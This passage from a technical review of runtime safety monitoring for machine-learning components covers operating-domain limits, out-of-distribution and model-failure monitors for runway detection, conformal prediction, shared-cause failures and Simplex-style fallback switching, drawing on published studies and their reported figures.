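The model's domain stops at sea level because there was too little takeoff data from lower runways to train on. The constituent must still handle a takeoff at −500 feet, so its other software must intercept the input and send it to an alternative function. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so unless the designers meant to exclude them, the difference in Mach number comes from a missing requirement that somebody will discover in service. A monitor that checked only the aircraft's overall flight envelope would raise no alarm in either case, because both conditions are normal for the aircraft.

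Other failures produce inputs that satisfy every written limit. A scaling error can turn an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, which looks like an ordinary takeoff. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking against a dissimilar source. A missing variable is worse, because an input can be measured correctly and still be invalid. The example's domain contains only altitude and airspeed, so if air temperature also affects the correct output, an input on a warm day may look normal but be invalid in that context. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty" and warn that monitoring may be unable to detect it, because if engineers could monitor for it, they would already have added the relevant variable to the domain. Checking the output helps only when the wrong output also falls outside its permitted range.

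A monitor can't test for a variable it wasn't given, which limits how much any monitor can contribute to the safety argument. The claim that the list of variables is complete therefore has to rest on analysis during design and on data from service.

### Deriving the limits from recorded data

Where experts can't write down the dependencies, engineers can try to recover them from operating records. The method of Christensen and colleagues starts with records labelled as inside the domain and, where available, others labelled as outside it. It merges near-duplicates and treats each remaining inside record as an anchor point, surrounded by a smooth bump that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. If αᵢ(x) is the height of the i-th bump at condition x, the overall score is

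α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

A condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Two bumps with heights 0.5 and 0.4 give a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so several moderately close records can together bring a condition inside the domain when none of them would alone.

The width of each bump depends on how closely the data are spaced around its anchor. Anchors in dense regions get bumps wide enough to bridge typical gaps between neighbours, while isolated anchors get much narrower ones. The algorithm then checks the score of each record labelled as outside. If a score is too high, the algorithm shrinks the bump that contributes most to it and repeats the check until all such records score below a chosen bound.

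The algorithm sets the threshold using a further set of inside records that it doesn't use as anchors. Suppose there are 99 of them and the engineer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly excluding a new record. The algorithm sorts the 99 scores and uses the fifth lowest. If the new record comes from the same source as these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 5 in 100. This guarantee covers only wrongful exclusion. Christensen and colleagues also prove that the shrinking always terminates, that the order of the records doesn't affect the result, and that the volume of the region where the derived and true domains disagree tends to zero as data accumulate, under stated assumptions.

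The method was tested on prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain was known. One prototype handles vertical manoeuvres, with 622,110 anchors, and the other handles horizontal ones, with 385,925. With a 10% budget for wrongful exclusion, more than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain, but it also rejected about 41% of the valid vertical conditions and 54% of the valid horizontal ones. These rates can exceed 10% because the budget applies to new records that resemble the old ones. Half the test conditions were drawn evenly from the whole range of each variable, including large regions that the recorded flights had never covered.

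The method mostly treats gaps in the data as outside the permitted domain. A common alternative, the convex hull, is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points, so it fills in the gaps. In one experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed from the vertical data a dangerous region where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from this region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it also had records from the region that were labelled as outside the domain.

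The threshold matters a lot when there are many variables and few records. In an artificial test with five variables and 1,000 anchors, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain. In separate tests that included the same five-variable domain, thresholds set from held-out records excluded at least 93.6% of outside points. Running the check on board looks feasible, at least for the vertical system, because 5,000 randomly chosen anchors gave nearly the same precision as all 622,110.

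The most important limitation is that the derived domain shows where data are dense, not necessarily where operation is safe. If a fleet has often driven too fast in fog and avoided accidents by luck, the domain will include fast driving in fog. Christensen and colleagues state this limitation themselves, and present their result as one piece of evidence within a safety case and as a supplement to expert judgement.

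### Learning the limits from simulated failures

Another approach labels conditions by whether the system met its safety requirement in them. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) ran the complete system in simulation, recorded the result, and learned a rule that predicts violations from signals available in operation. They applied this to TaxiNet, the runway-following network, in a flight simulator. The requirement was that the aircraft come within 2.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there.

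Torfah and colleagues generated 500 simulated runs with varying weather, times of day and starting positions. They labelled each moment by how the aircraft behaved shortly afterwards, starting 5 time steps later so that a warning would leave time to respond. Short deviations didn't count as failures, since the aircraft recovers from these by itself. The learning algorithm then produced a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the signals that ends in "alarm" or "no alarm". Missed dangers were weighted more heavily than false alarms during learning.

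The first tree used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. The algorithm had no information about shadows, but the tree raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused errors in the network's output, and raised far fewer under heavy cloud. The aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near the markers at 1,000 feet, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline. A second tree also used information about skid marks over the last 10 time steps. After 10 steps on the marks, it switched to a backup controller that stood in for a human pilot, and it switched back once the aircraft had passed them.

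Torfah and colleagues recommend against using the camera images or the network's output as signals for this monitor. Weather and time of day don't depend on the camera, so a camera fault can't corrupt them. Skid marks are less convenient because the simulator supplies their position, whereas a real aircraft would need a runway survey or another sensor. The published results are mostly descriptions and example runs, so they show that the method can find real weaknesses but not how many it misses.

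The statistical guarantee for such a rule is usually that it is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With enough training data, the rule is very likely to be right about most of what the system encounters. In a standard version, the algorithm chooses among H candidate rules using n independent labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate in the examples is within ε of its true error rate if

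n ≥ ln(2H/δ) / (2ε²)

For a million candidate rules, a margin of 2 percentage points and 99% confidence, n is about 24,000 examples. With 500 examples, the margin would be about 14 points. A simulated run can supply many examples, but neighbouring moments in the same run are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples.

"True error rate" here means the rate in the simulator. The TaxiNet runs took place between 6 am and 6 pm, with rain in a third of them, so a guarantee based on them would not cover taxiing at night. An average error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. If only 1% of situations are dangerous, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 1%, even though it misses every dangerous situation.

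### Searching for counterexamples

Random runs seldom contain rare failures, so engineers can use each monitor's mistakes to train the next one. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) develops this into a framework and evaluates it on automated driving. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, describes a variation of this training loop in detail.

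By definition, a history of observations belongs to the domain only if no continuation over the next d steps can violate the requirement, whatever the true state behind those observations. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm even if only one continuation in a thousand ends in a crash. No finite set of simulations can establish that every continuation meets the requirement, so the loop searches for an approximation of the domain.

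In the thesis, a simulated car has to avoid a parked one. The monitor has to predict a collision one second ahead from the distance between each front corner of the car and the parked car, the rate at which each distance changes, and the steering angle, all over five time steps. After training a first tree, Cluitmans installed it in the simulated car, which braked at every alarm, and ran 2,000 new simulations. Cluitmans then added the cases that the tree had misclassified to the training data and repeated the cycle, running it 50 times in all.

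In the simplest scenario, the monitor also received a signal showing whether both cars were in the same lane, which by construction decided whether they would crash. The tree learned to use this signal, and no collisions occurred. In a somewhat harder scenario without the signal, collisions fell to almost zero after about 20 cycles while the alarm rate stayed roughly constant. In the hardest scenario, where the car pulls out from behind the parked one, the alarm rate rose towards 100% in some cycles. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting and considers the monitor better at the start of the process than at the end.

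More counterexamples can therefore make a monitor worse, and counting collisions alone wouldn't reveal this, since a car that always brakes rarely hits anything. False alarms are hard to count here because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so Cluitmans instead measured the share of runs with any alarm. Even in the middle scenario, the final tree had 213 nodes, too many to print legibly in the thesis, which weakens the usual argument that people can inspect a decision tree.

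### When nobody can write the full specification

An obvious objection to writing limits this way is that engineers use learned components for tasks such as perception because nobody can fully specify correct behaviour there. If they could write down every condition under which a network recognises a centreline, they would have little need for the network.

Torfah and colleagues accept much of this and see little hope for a perfectly correct monitor. They propose specifying the behaviour of the whole system, such as whether the aircraft is within 2.5 metres of the centreline, because this can be measured even though nobody can define "a correctly interpreted image" for every image. Simulation then helps to find the conditions that lead to failure. They also argue that a monitor can be useful even if it raises false alarms and misses some dangers, provided that it misses few. Graded evidence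 can also help. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a doctoral thesis at Waterloo, uses failure probabilities from offline tests as a starting point for monitoring on the road.

The reply works for failures that the simulator can reproduce and the signals can reveal, but it doesn't deal with the missing variable. Researchers included skid marks in the TaxiNet monitor because they had watched simulated aircraft leave the runway and worked out why. If the simulator had drawn clean runways, they would have had no reason to look for the marks. For environments whose relevant objects are largely unknown, Torfah and colleagues point to research on deriving assumptions that a system could check with its own sensors, but they describe the work so far as very preliminary.

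A learned limit also needs to be checked itself. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors of unfamiliar inputs out of their comparison partly because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and operating domain. A short decision tree or a fixed formula is easier to defend, but it may describe the true boundary less accurately.

Because of this objection, an engineer can't claim that the written domain is complete, but partial limits are still useful. An engineer can combine the approaches by permitting a condition only if it satisfies the expert's limits, lies close enough to recorded data and triggers no alarm from the rule learned in simulation. In the example of the fleet that drove too fast in fog, the stopping-distance formula would rule out the speed even though it matched the recorded data. Each added test can only shrink the permitted set, so a faulty test can't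 admit a condition that another excludes. It can, however, stop the vehicle unnecessarily. If three tests each had a 5% false-alarm rate and their false alarms were independent, together they would reject about 14% of harmless conditions.

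## Detecting that the limits no longer hold

An aircraft on approach can satisfy every written limit while its neural network mistakes a taxiway for the runway. A monitor that checks only the written limits will miss this error, so engineers also use monitors that examine the images or the network itself. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares all three kinds of monitor on one task, runway detection in images taken during landing.

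None of these monitors can compare the network's outputs with the correct ones, because nobody supplies the correct outputs in service. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, that engineers then have to rely on proxies, such as a shift in the input data.

### What each kind of monitor checks

A domain monitor checks whether the stated operating conditions hold, usually with sensors other than the one that feeds the network. The simplest algorithm is a list of range rules. In the runway experiment, the aircraft must be inside a "landing cone" defined by six measurements.

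| Measurement | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The monitor rejects the image if any measurement is out of range. Rules like these are easy to verify, and the measurements can come from satellite navigation and inertial sensors instead of the camera. However, the stated domain also requires clear daylight, visible markings and an unobstructed runway. The monitor checks none of these, because the dataset doesn't record the weather.

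An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues measure four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a curve to the values of each property across the training images and set quantile limits that cut off the extremes, for example 1% at each end. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four values is beyond a limit. With 1% cut from each end of all four curves, it should reject at most 8% of images from the same source as the training data. It can miss an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary, such as many edges in a dark image.

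A model-failure monitor looks for signs of error in what the network computes, which researchers call "out-of-model-scope" detection. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes one algorithm for this, box abstraction. An engineer runs the trained network on its training images and records the activations, the numbers that a chosen layer produces for each image. The engineer groups similar sets of activations and stores the lowest and highest value of each number in each group. These values define the smallest box that contains the group. During operation, the monitor accepts the network's output for an image only if the image's activations fall inside one of the boxes.

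Suppose the layer produces only two numbers, and one group contains (0.2, 0.9), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.7). Its box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first number and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the second. The monitor would accept (0.35, 0.75) and reject (0.8, 0.75). Grouping matters because a single box around two distant clusters would also cover the empty space between them.

The engineer should leave out training images that the network gets wrong when building the monitor's boxes, because this takes almost no effort and slightly improves detection. One network in Guérin and colleagues' experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the activations for such images often lay far from the rest, which stretched the boxes. Removing them raised the average share of errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with no visible change in the share of alarms that were justified (68%).

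### The runway-detection experiment

Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public dataset of landing images. Its training set has 12,212 synthetic images generated with Google Earth Studio, but only 7,868 of them, about 64%, were inside the landing cone. This simple count was enough to show that the training set did not match the stated domain. The true match may be worse, since the count covered only the aircraft's position and attitude.

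The researchers removed the images outside the cone before training. Otherwise the network would have learned partly from conditions it was never meant to work in, and the out-of-distribution monitor would have classed those conditions as in-distribution. They then trained a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of 5 other runways. Splitting the images by runway prevented near-identical pictures from appearing in both sets.

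The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways. The researchers counted the output for an image as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. The domain and out-of-distribution monitors ran before the network, and the model-failure monitor ran after it.

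Three metrics describe the results. Let f(xᵢ) be the network's output for image i, yᵢ the correct answer, and m(xᵢ) the monitor's decision, where 1 means reject and 0 means accept. For n images:

Safety gain = (number of images with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1) / n

Residual hazard = (number of images with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 0) / n

Availability cost = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1) / n

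Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, which was 0.202 in this test.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Model-failure | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Domain and out-of-distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Domain and model-failure | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
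| Out-of-distribution and model-failure | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined gain is not far below the sum of their separate gains. However, the monitors also rejected about 39% of the correct outputs, an availability cost of 0.311.

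Choosing which images to reject accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting the same share at random would have reduced the hazard to about 0.120. Among the outputs that the monitors accepted, 17.7% were still wrong, compared with 20.2% before. About 38% of the model-failure monitor's rejections were real errors, compared with 21% to 22% for the other two monitors, which is barely above the network's overall error rate.

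This comparison is slightly unfair to the domain monitor. The network did almost as well outside the landing cone as inside it, so rejecting images from outside removed few errors. But an assurance case based on tests inside the cone does not cover flight outside it, and the monitor keeps the system where the evidence applies. A similar argument holds for the out-of-distribution monitor.

The monitors were deliberately simple. A network that fails on a fifth of its images is far from ready to guide a landing, and the researchers also consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

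### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images with added brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or noise, each at three severity levels. They left out the domain monitor because the corruptions did not change the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. The table gives the results at the highest severity, with each monitor used alone.

| Corruption | Error rate with no monitor | Out-of-distribution monitor: hazard / cost | Model-failure monitor: hazard / cost |
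|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.605 | 0.000 / 0.395 | 0.401 / 0.098 |
| Defocus blur | 0.616 | 0.000 / 0.384 | 0.486 / 0.154 |
| Fog | 0.293 | 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.213 / 0.090 |
| Frosted blur | 0.407 | 0.124 / 0.433 | 0.324 / 0.104 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.000 / 0.184 | 0.769 / 0.085 |

The hazard is zero in those three rows because the monitor rejected every image, as shown by the error rate and the availability cost adding up to 1. Across all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, the out-of-distribution monitor reduced the hazard to zero six times. In five of them it rejected every image, and in the sixth, mild noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images although the network was right on 68% of them.

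Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such corruptions are rare. That is reasonable for heavy sensor noise, since few people would want to continue a camera-guided landing with it, but less convincing for fog. In the mildest fog, the network's error rate was 0.242, only a little worse than on clean images, yet the monitor rejected 40% of the images. In the heaviest fog, the monitor rejected about 95%, while the network was correct on about 71% of the images.

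The monitor also missed frosted blur of medium severity, which nearly doubled the error rate, to 0.386. It rejected about 19% of these images, the same share as of clean ones. Evidently this blur hardly affects brightness, saturation, entropy or edges in ways the quantile limits can detect. The residual hazard was 0.327, so most of the errors got past the monitor.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

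Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers have been testing monitors on the wrong question. Many publications measure how well a monitor separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, whereas safety depends on whether it separates right outputs from wrong ones. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

scope of f = { x : f(x) = correct answer for x }

The set of inputs a network handles correctly differs from the set of familiar inputs in two ways. The network may generalise correctly to an unfamiliar image, and rejecting that image then reduces availability with no benefit. It may also be wrong about an image much like those it trained on, and a monitor that accepts everything familiar will miss the error.

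"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs of animals and vehicles in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step clearly marks where the pictures stop being familiar. But if someone has labelled the image, we can check whether an output is right. These checks also show that the boundary depends on the network, since a better one would fail only after more brightening.

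To measure how much the difference matters, the researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of which images came from outside the original dataset. They tested it in 54 scenarios, combining two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The most favourable scenarios used images of things the network had no label for, so every answer about them was wrong. Even then, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker. The researchers also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether they counted errors caught or unfamiliar images caught. The box method was clearly the most cautious on the first measure but not on the second.

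The exact percentages depend on how many familiar and unfamiliar images a test contains. Whatever the mix, an assurance case can't use a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs as evidence that a monitor catches errors.

There is still a reason to reject unfamiliar inputs. Engineers need labelled examples of errors to count them, and the worst failures in service may be ones for which nobody collected examples. Even when a network is right about an unfamiliar image, the test evidence gave no grounds to expect it. Without tests on such images, a reviewer would find it hard to accept the claim that the network usually works on them.

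### Looking for the runway inside the network

A newer monitor checks whether a network's internal features contain what the task requires. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The researchers broke down each patch's description into a combination of at most eight of 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms.

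They then sorted the atoms into "content" and "style". Their dataset, LARDv2, shows runway approaches from four sources: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two collections of satellite images. An atom that appears about equally often in all four probably represents something they share, such as a runway edge, while one that appears mainly in one source probably reflects that source's colours or rendering. The researchers classed the more evenly spread half as content and the other half as style. By their measure, content atoms accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance.

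The monitor records which atoms are active in the part of the image that the network relies on. It treats the output as unusable by default, and each atom in a selected set can only raise its confidence. With 34 atoms, the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one was 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The bad images in this test were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the result shows that the monitor can usually detect whether a runway is in the picture. A landing system also has to detect much smaller errors. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach. Their network's median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean was 4.4, and the test doesn't show whether the monitor would flag the larger errors. The reliance figure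 is also weak evidence of quality, because a second network, which wasn't pretrained on other images, relied on content almost as much (80%) but had a mean error of 7.4 pixels.

### Conformal prediction

The monitors described so far have no guaranteed error rate. Conformal prediction provides one by measuring a model's errors on a separate set of labelled examples. It uses the same ranking argument that Christensen and colleagues use to set the threshold for wrongful exclusion when they derive limits from data.

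Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, apply it to the box that a detector draws around a runway. The next stage of a landing system crops the image to this box, so a box that cuts off a corner can ruin the position estimate. For each calibration image, they measure how far the predicted box falls short of the true one on each of its four sides. They choose a permitted failure rate α and divide it equally among the sides. With n calibration images, the margin for each side is the k-th smallest shortfall on that side, where

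k = ⌈(1 − α/4)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean "round up". For α = 0.3 and 99 images, k is 93. The system then enlarges every new box by these margins, and the enlarged box contains the whole runway with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 70%.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means shuffling the calibration images and the new image together would not change their joint probability. The new image is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of difficulty. If the calibration images show clear days and the new one shows fog, the new image is more likely to rank near the difficult end, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all images, so it can hide failures concentrated in a rare condition such as fog, as the error rate of a learned limit can.

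In Zouzou and colleagues' tests, between 74% and 77% of the enlarged boxes contained the runway. This was somewhat above the 70% target, probably because dividing the failure rate among four sides is a conservative method. The average margins were about 7 to 12 pixels. Without enlargement, very few boxes contained the whole runway, although both detectors scored above 96% on the usual measure of overlap. The 70% target was only for demonstration, and a stricter one would need larger boxes.

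A monitor needs a measure that changes with the input, so it can't rely on fixed margins, which are the same for an easy image and one the model can't classify. For classification, a conformal method can return every label that remains plausible, and the system can raise an alarm when there is more than one. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) uses this approach to keep the error rate within a chosen bound while limiting the number of inputs that the monitor can't decide. The paper demonstrates it on a wall-following robot, speaker recognition and traffic sign recognition.

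Another option is to predict the chance that the whole system will stay safe. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) does this for a simulated racing car that steers from images. The researchers group predictions of similar confidence, repeatedly draw samples from each group, and compare the average predicted chance with the share of cases that stayed safe. Conformal prediction turns these differences into a bound c. If the average prediction is 0.90 and c is 0.05, the true average should be between 0.85 and 0.95 in at least a chosen share of samples. Because the bound applies to averages, it gives little assurance about the prediction at any particular bend. The researchers also resampled their data so that half the cases were unsafe. On a track where only 1 case in 100 was unsafe, the same images should produce much higher predicted chances of safety, so the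 system would need recalibrating.

### Confidence in separate assumptions

Formal verification can prove that a vehicle is safe under certain assumptions, and a monitor can then estimate whether those assumptions still hold. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) describes an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar and avoids obstacles. Its safety proof always depends on three assumptions: the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers, it moves as the model predicts, and its estimates of the distance and direction to the pipeline are accurate enough.

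The other assumptions depend on the situation. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and its estimated distance accurate. If it has detected none, it must not have missed one. (The printed formula swaps the assumptions about false and missed detections, apparently by mistake, so this version follows the paper's explanation.) Including an irrelevant assumption lowers the calculated confidence and causes needless alarms.

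*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) develops a way to calculate the probability that a set of assumptions holds. A separate monitor for each assumption outputs the probability that it holds. Engineers calibrate each monitor with test data so that, for example, the assumption holds about 80% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.8. If two assumptions must both hold, the simplest rule multiplies their probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

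They tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle. For the car, the average gap between predicted and actual safety was 0.285 with one monitor, 0.241 with the other and 0.129 with their product. For the underwater vehicle, the product's gap was 0.107, hardly better than the best single monitor's 0.111. At its worst, the product still overstated the chance of safety by about 0.18 in both studies. Squaring the product removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but more than doubled the average gap. For the car, squaring hardly reduced the overstatement.

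Multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent. Ruchkin and colleagues call this conservative unless violations share a cause, but the direction of the error depends on the formula, and a shared cause does the most damage where there is redundancy. Suppose two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together. If both must hold, the true probability is 0.9 and the product is 0.81, which is too cautious. If only one must hold, as with two redundant sensors, assuming independence gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, but the true probability is still 0.9, so the risk of failure is ten times the calculated risk.

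### Monitors that people can read

An alarm is more useful to an engineer if it comes with a reason. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns which conditions make a car's object detector unreliable. It groups driving images by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and represents each group by a typical example. It formed ten groups from about 6,100 images and linked two of the groups to unreliable detection. One covered dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights. The researchers converted these two groups into written exclusions from the operating domain and used the error rates of the other groups as evidence in an assurance case.

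The monitor was much worse at catching errors. Its availability cost was only 0.014, but its residual hazard was 0.397, compared with 0.194 for a monitor that decided at random. When the researchers counted only missed cars that could lead to a collision, its safety gain was zero. They attribute the low gain to the restricted domain, which they say leaves little for a monitor to improve. That explanation is hard to accept for ordinary errors, since the detector was still wrong in about 41% of cases inside the domain.

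The comparison with other monitors also needs care because the published results are inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor tested on the same detector and images, but the sum varies from about 0.40 to 0.47. The sums match for the decision tree and the new monitor, so these two can be compared more directly. The tree caught about 47% of the errors at an availability cost of 0.206, and the new monitor caught about 4%. The readable groups therefore seem more useful for writing limits than for enforcing them.

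In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start with a hazard for a self-parking car, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace the events and conditions that could cause it. They divide each condition into ranges. Fog, for example, has five levels, from visibility of at least 1,610 metres down to less than 60 metres, and rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the data and the model. During operation, the car enters its current measurements into the network and obtains an estimate of how likely the detector is to work correctly, along with the variance of that estimate.

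This lets the same detector output carry less weight in fog than in clear air, which a fixed confidence threshold doesn't do. It also lets reviewers inspect the rules and notice odd ones. The researchers refined some limits with a decision tree learned from simulations. At high speed in heavier rain, one branch of the tree places visibility up to about 2,600 metres inside the domain and better visibility outside it. A reviewer who saw that rule would probably suspect a quirk of the simulated data, but the same quirk would be much harder to find in a neural monitor.

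### When the monitor fails along with the controller

One cause, such as droplets on a shared lens, can disable a controller and its monitor together. This happened in the noise test of the runway experiment. On clean images, the model-failure monitor caught about 20% of the network's errors. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong four times as often, and the monitor caught only about 6% of its errors. The monitor also rejected 46% of the correct outputs, so when it raised an alarm in these conditions, the network was probably correct.

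Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the network's internal signals, so whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. A more specific reason may also be that the network draws no box when noise hides the runway completely. The monitor examines the activations behind each box, so without one it has nothing to examine and may raise no alarm.

A monitor that doesn't share the controller's sensor can miss faults in that sensor. The domain monitor in the experiment doesn't use the camera, so a corrupted image can't mislead it, but it also can't detect the corruption. An independent monitor helps only if it measures something that changes when the controller fails. A separate visibility sensor would detect fog but not a dirty camera lens.

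A monitor and a controller that use different methods can still fail on the same inputs if they were built from the same data. The quantile limits and the activation boxes both came from the images that trained the detector. If those images contain no runways with worn markings, the detector may fail on one, and the monitors were also built without examples of the problem. Wrong labels cause a similar problem, because an engineer who builds an activation box from only the "correct" outputs may include mistakes.

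Some blind spots come from the task itself. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a consistency check from satellite navigation, in which a receiver uses surplus measurements to find a faulty one. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the two surplus numbers can reveal a misplaced corner. But if the network locates all four corners of a neighboring parallel runway instead, the coordinates are consistent with each other and the check misses the error. This is a realistic concern because about 64% of the images in LARDv2 come from airports with parallel runways.

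One common defence is to compare two different networks. Zouzou and colleagues found no clear correlation between the accuracy of their two runway detectors on the same images, which suggests one might catch some of the other's mistakes. The evidence is limited, because both detectors were very accurate and most of the differences were probably small. Both detectors were also trained on the same synthetic images, so the result is weak evidence about whether both would fail on a snow-covered runway.

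Ruchkin and colleagues model a known shared cause directly. In murky water, one blurred sonar image can lead the underwater vehicle to miss an obstacle, report a false one or misjudge a distance. They therefore propose a joint probability model for all the assumptions that depend on the same component, instead of multiplying separate confidences. This works for causes that engineers have identified. To look for others, engineers can deliberately degrade a shared sensor and count how often the monitor misses an error in each condition. The corrupted runway images make this kind of test possible. For frosted blur of medium severity, the out-of-distribution and model-failure monitors together still missed 71% of the network's errors.

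## Handing control to a fallback in time

When a monitor rejects the learned controller's output, another controller has to take over the car's steering and braking early enough to prevent an accident.

### A capable controller, a simple one and a switch

The standard design, the Simplex architecture from the 1990s, has a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified fallback, and a switch that decides which of the two is in control. The safety proof does not depend on how the capable controller works (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021), so developers can retrain a neural network without reverifying the fallback and the switch. The two controllers should also work differently, because extra copies of a learned component remain vulnerable to any design fault they share, as Bansal and colleagues point out.

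The capable controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Cockpit warnings and radio calls from the instructor had no effect. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

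*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact switching rule for robots. Every Δ seconds, the switch checks whether any commands could take the robot out of its safe region within the next 2Δ seconds. If so, the fallback takes over. One Δ covers the wait until the next check, and the other gives the fallback time to run at least once. The capable controller regains control only in a smaller region, from which no commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ seconds. Like hysteresis, this stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

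Switching to the fallback provably keeps the robot in the safe region, whatever the capable controller does, provided that the fallback can keep it there indefinitely from any starting point inside. The proof also assumes that every command belongs to a known set and that the state estimate is accurate within known bounds. It no longer applies if the switch relies on a network's distance estimate that is wrong by more than those bounds. In the drone case study, the obstacles were fixed and mapped in advance, and there was no wind.

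### The states from which the fallback can recover

Whenever control switches to the fallback, the system must be in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. These states form the recoverable set, which is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it.

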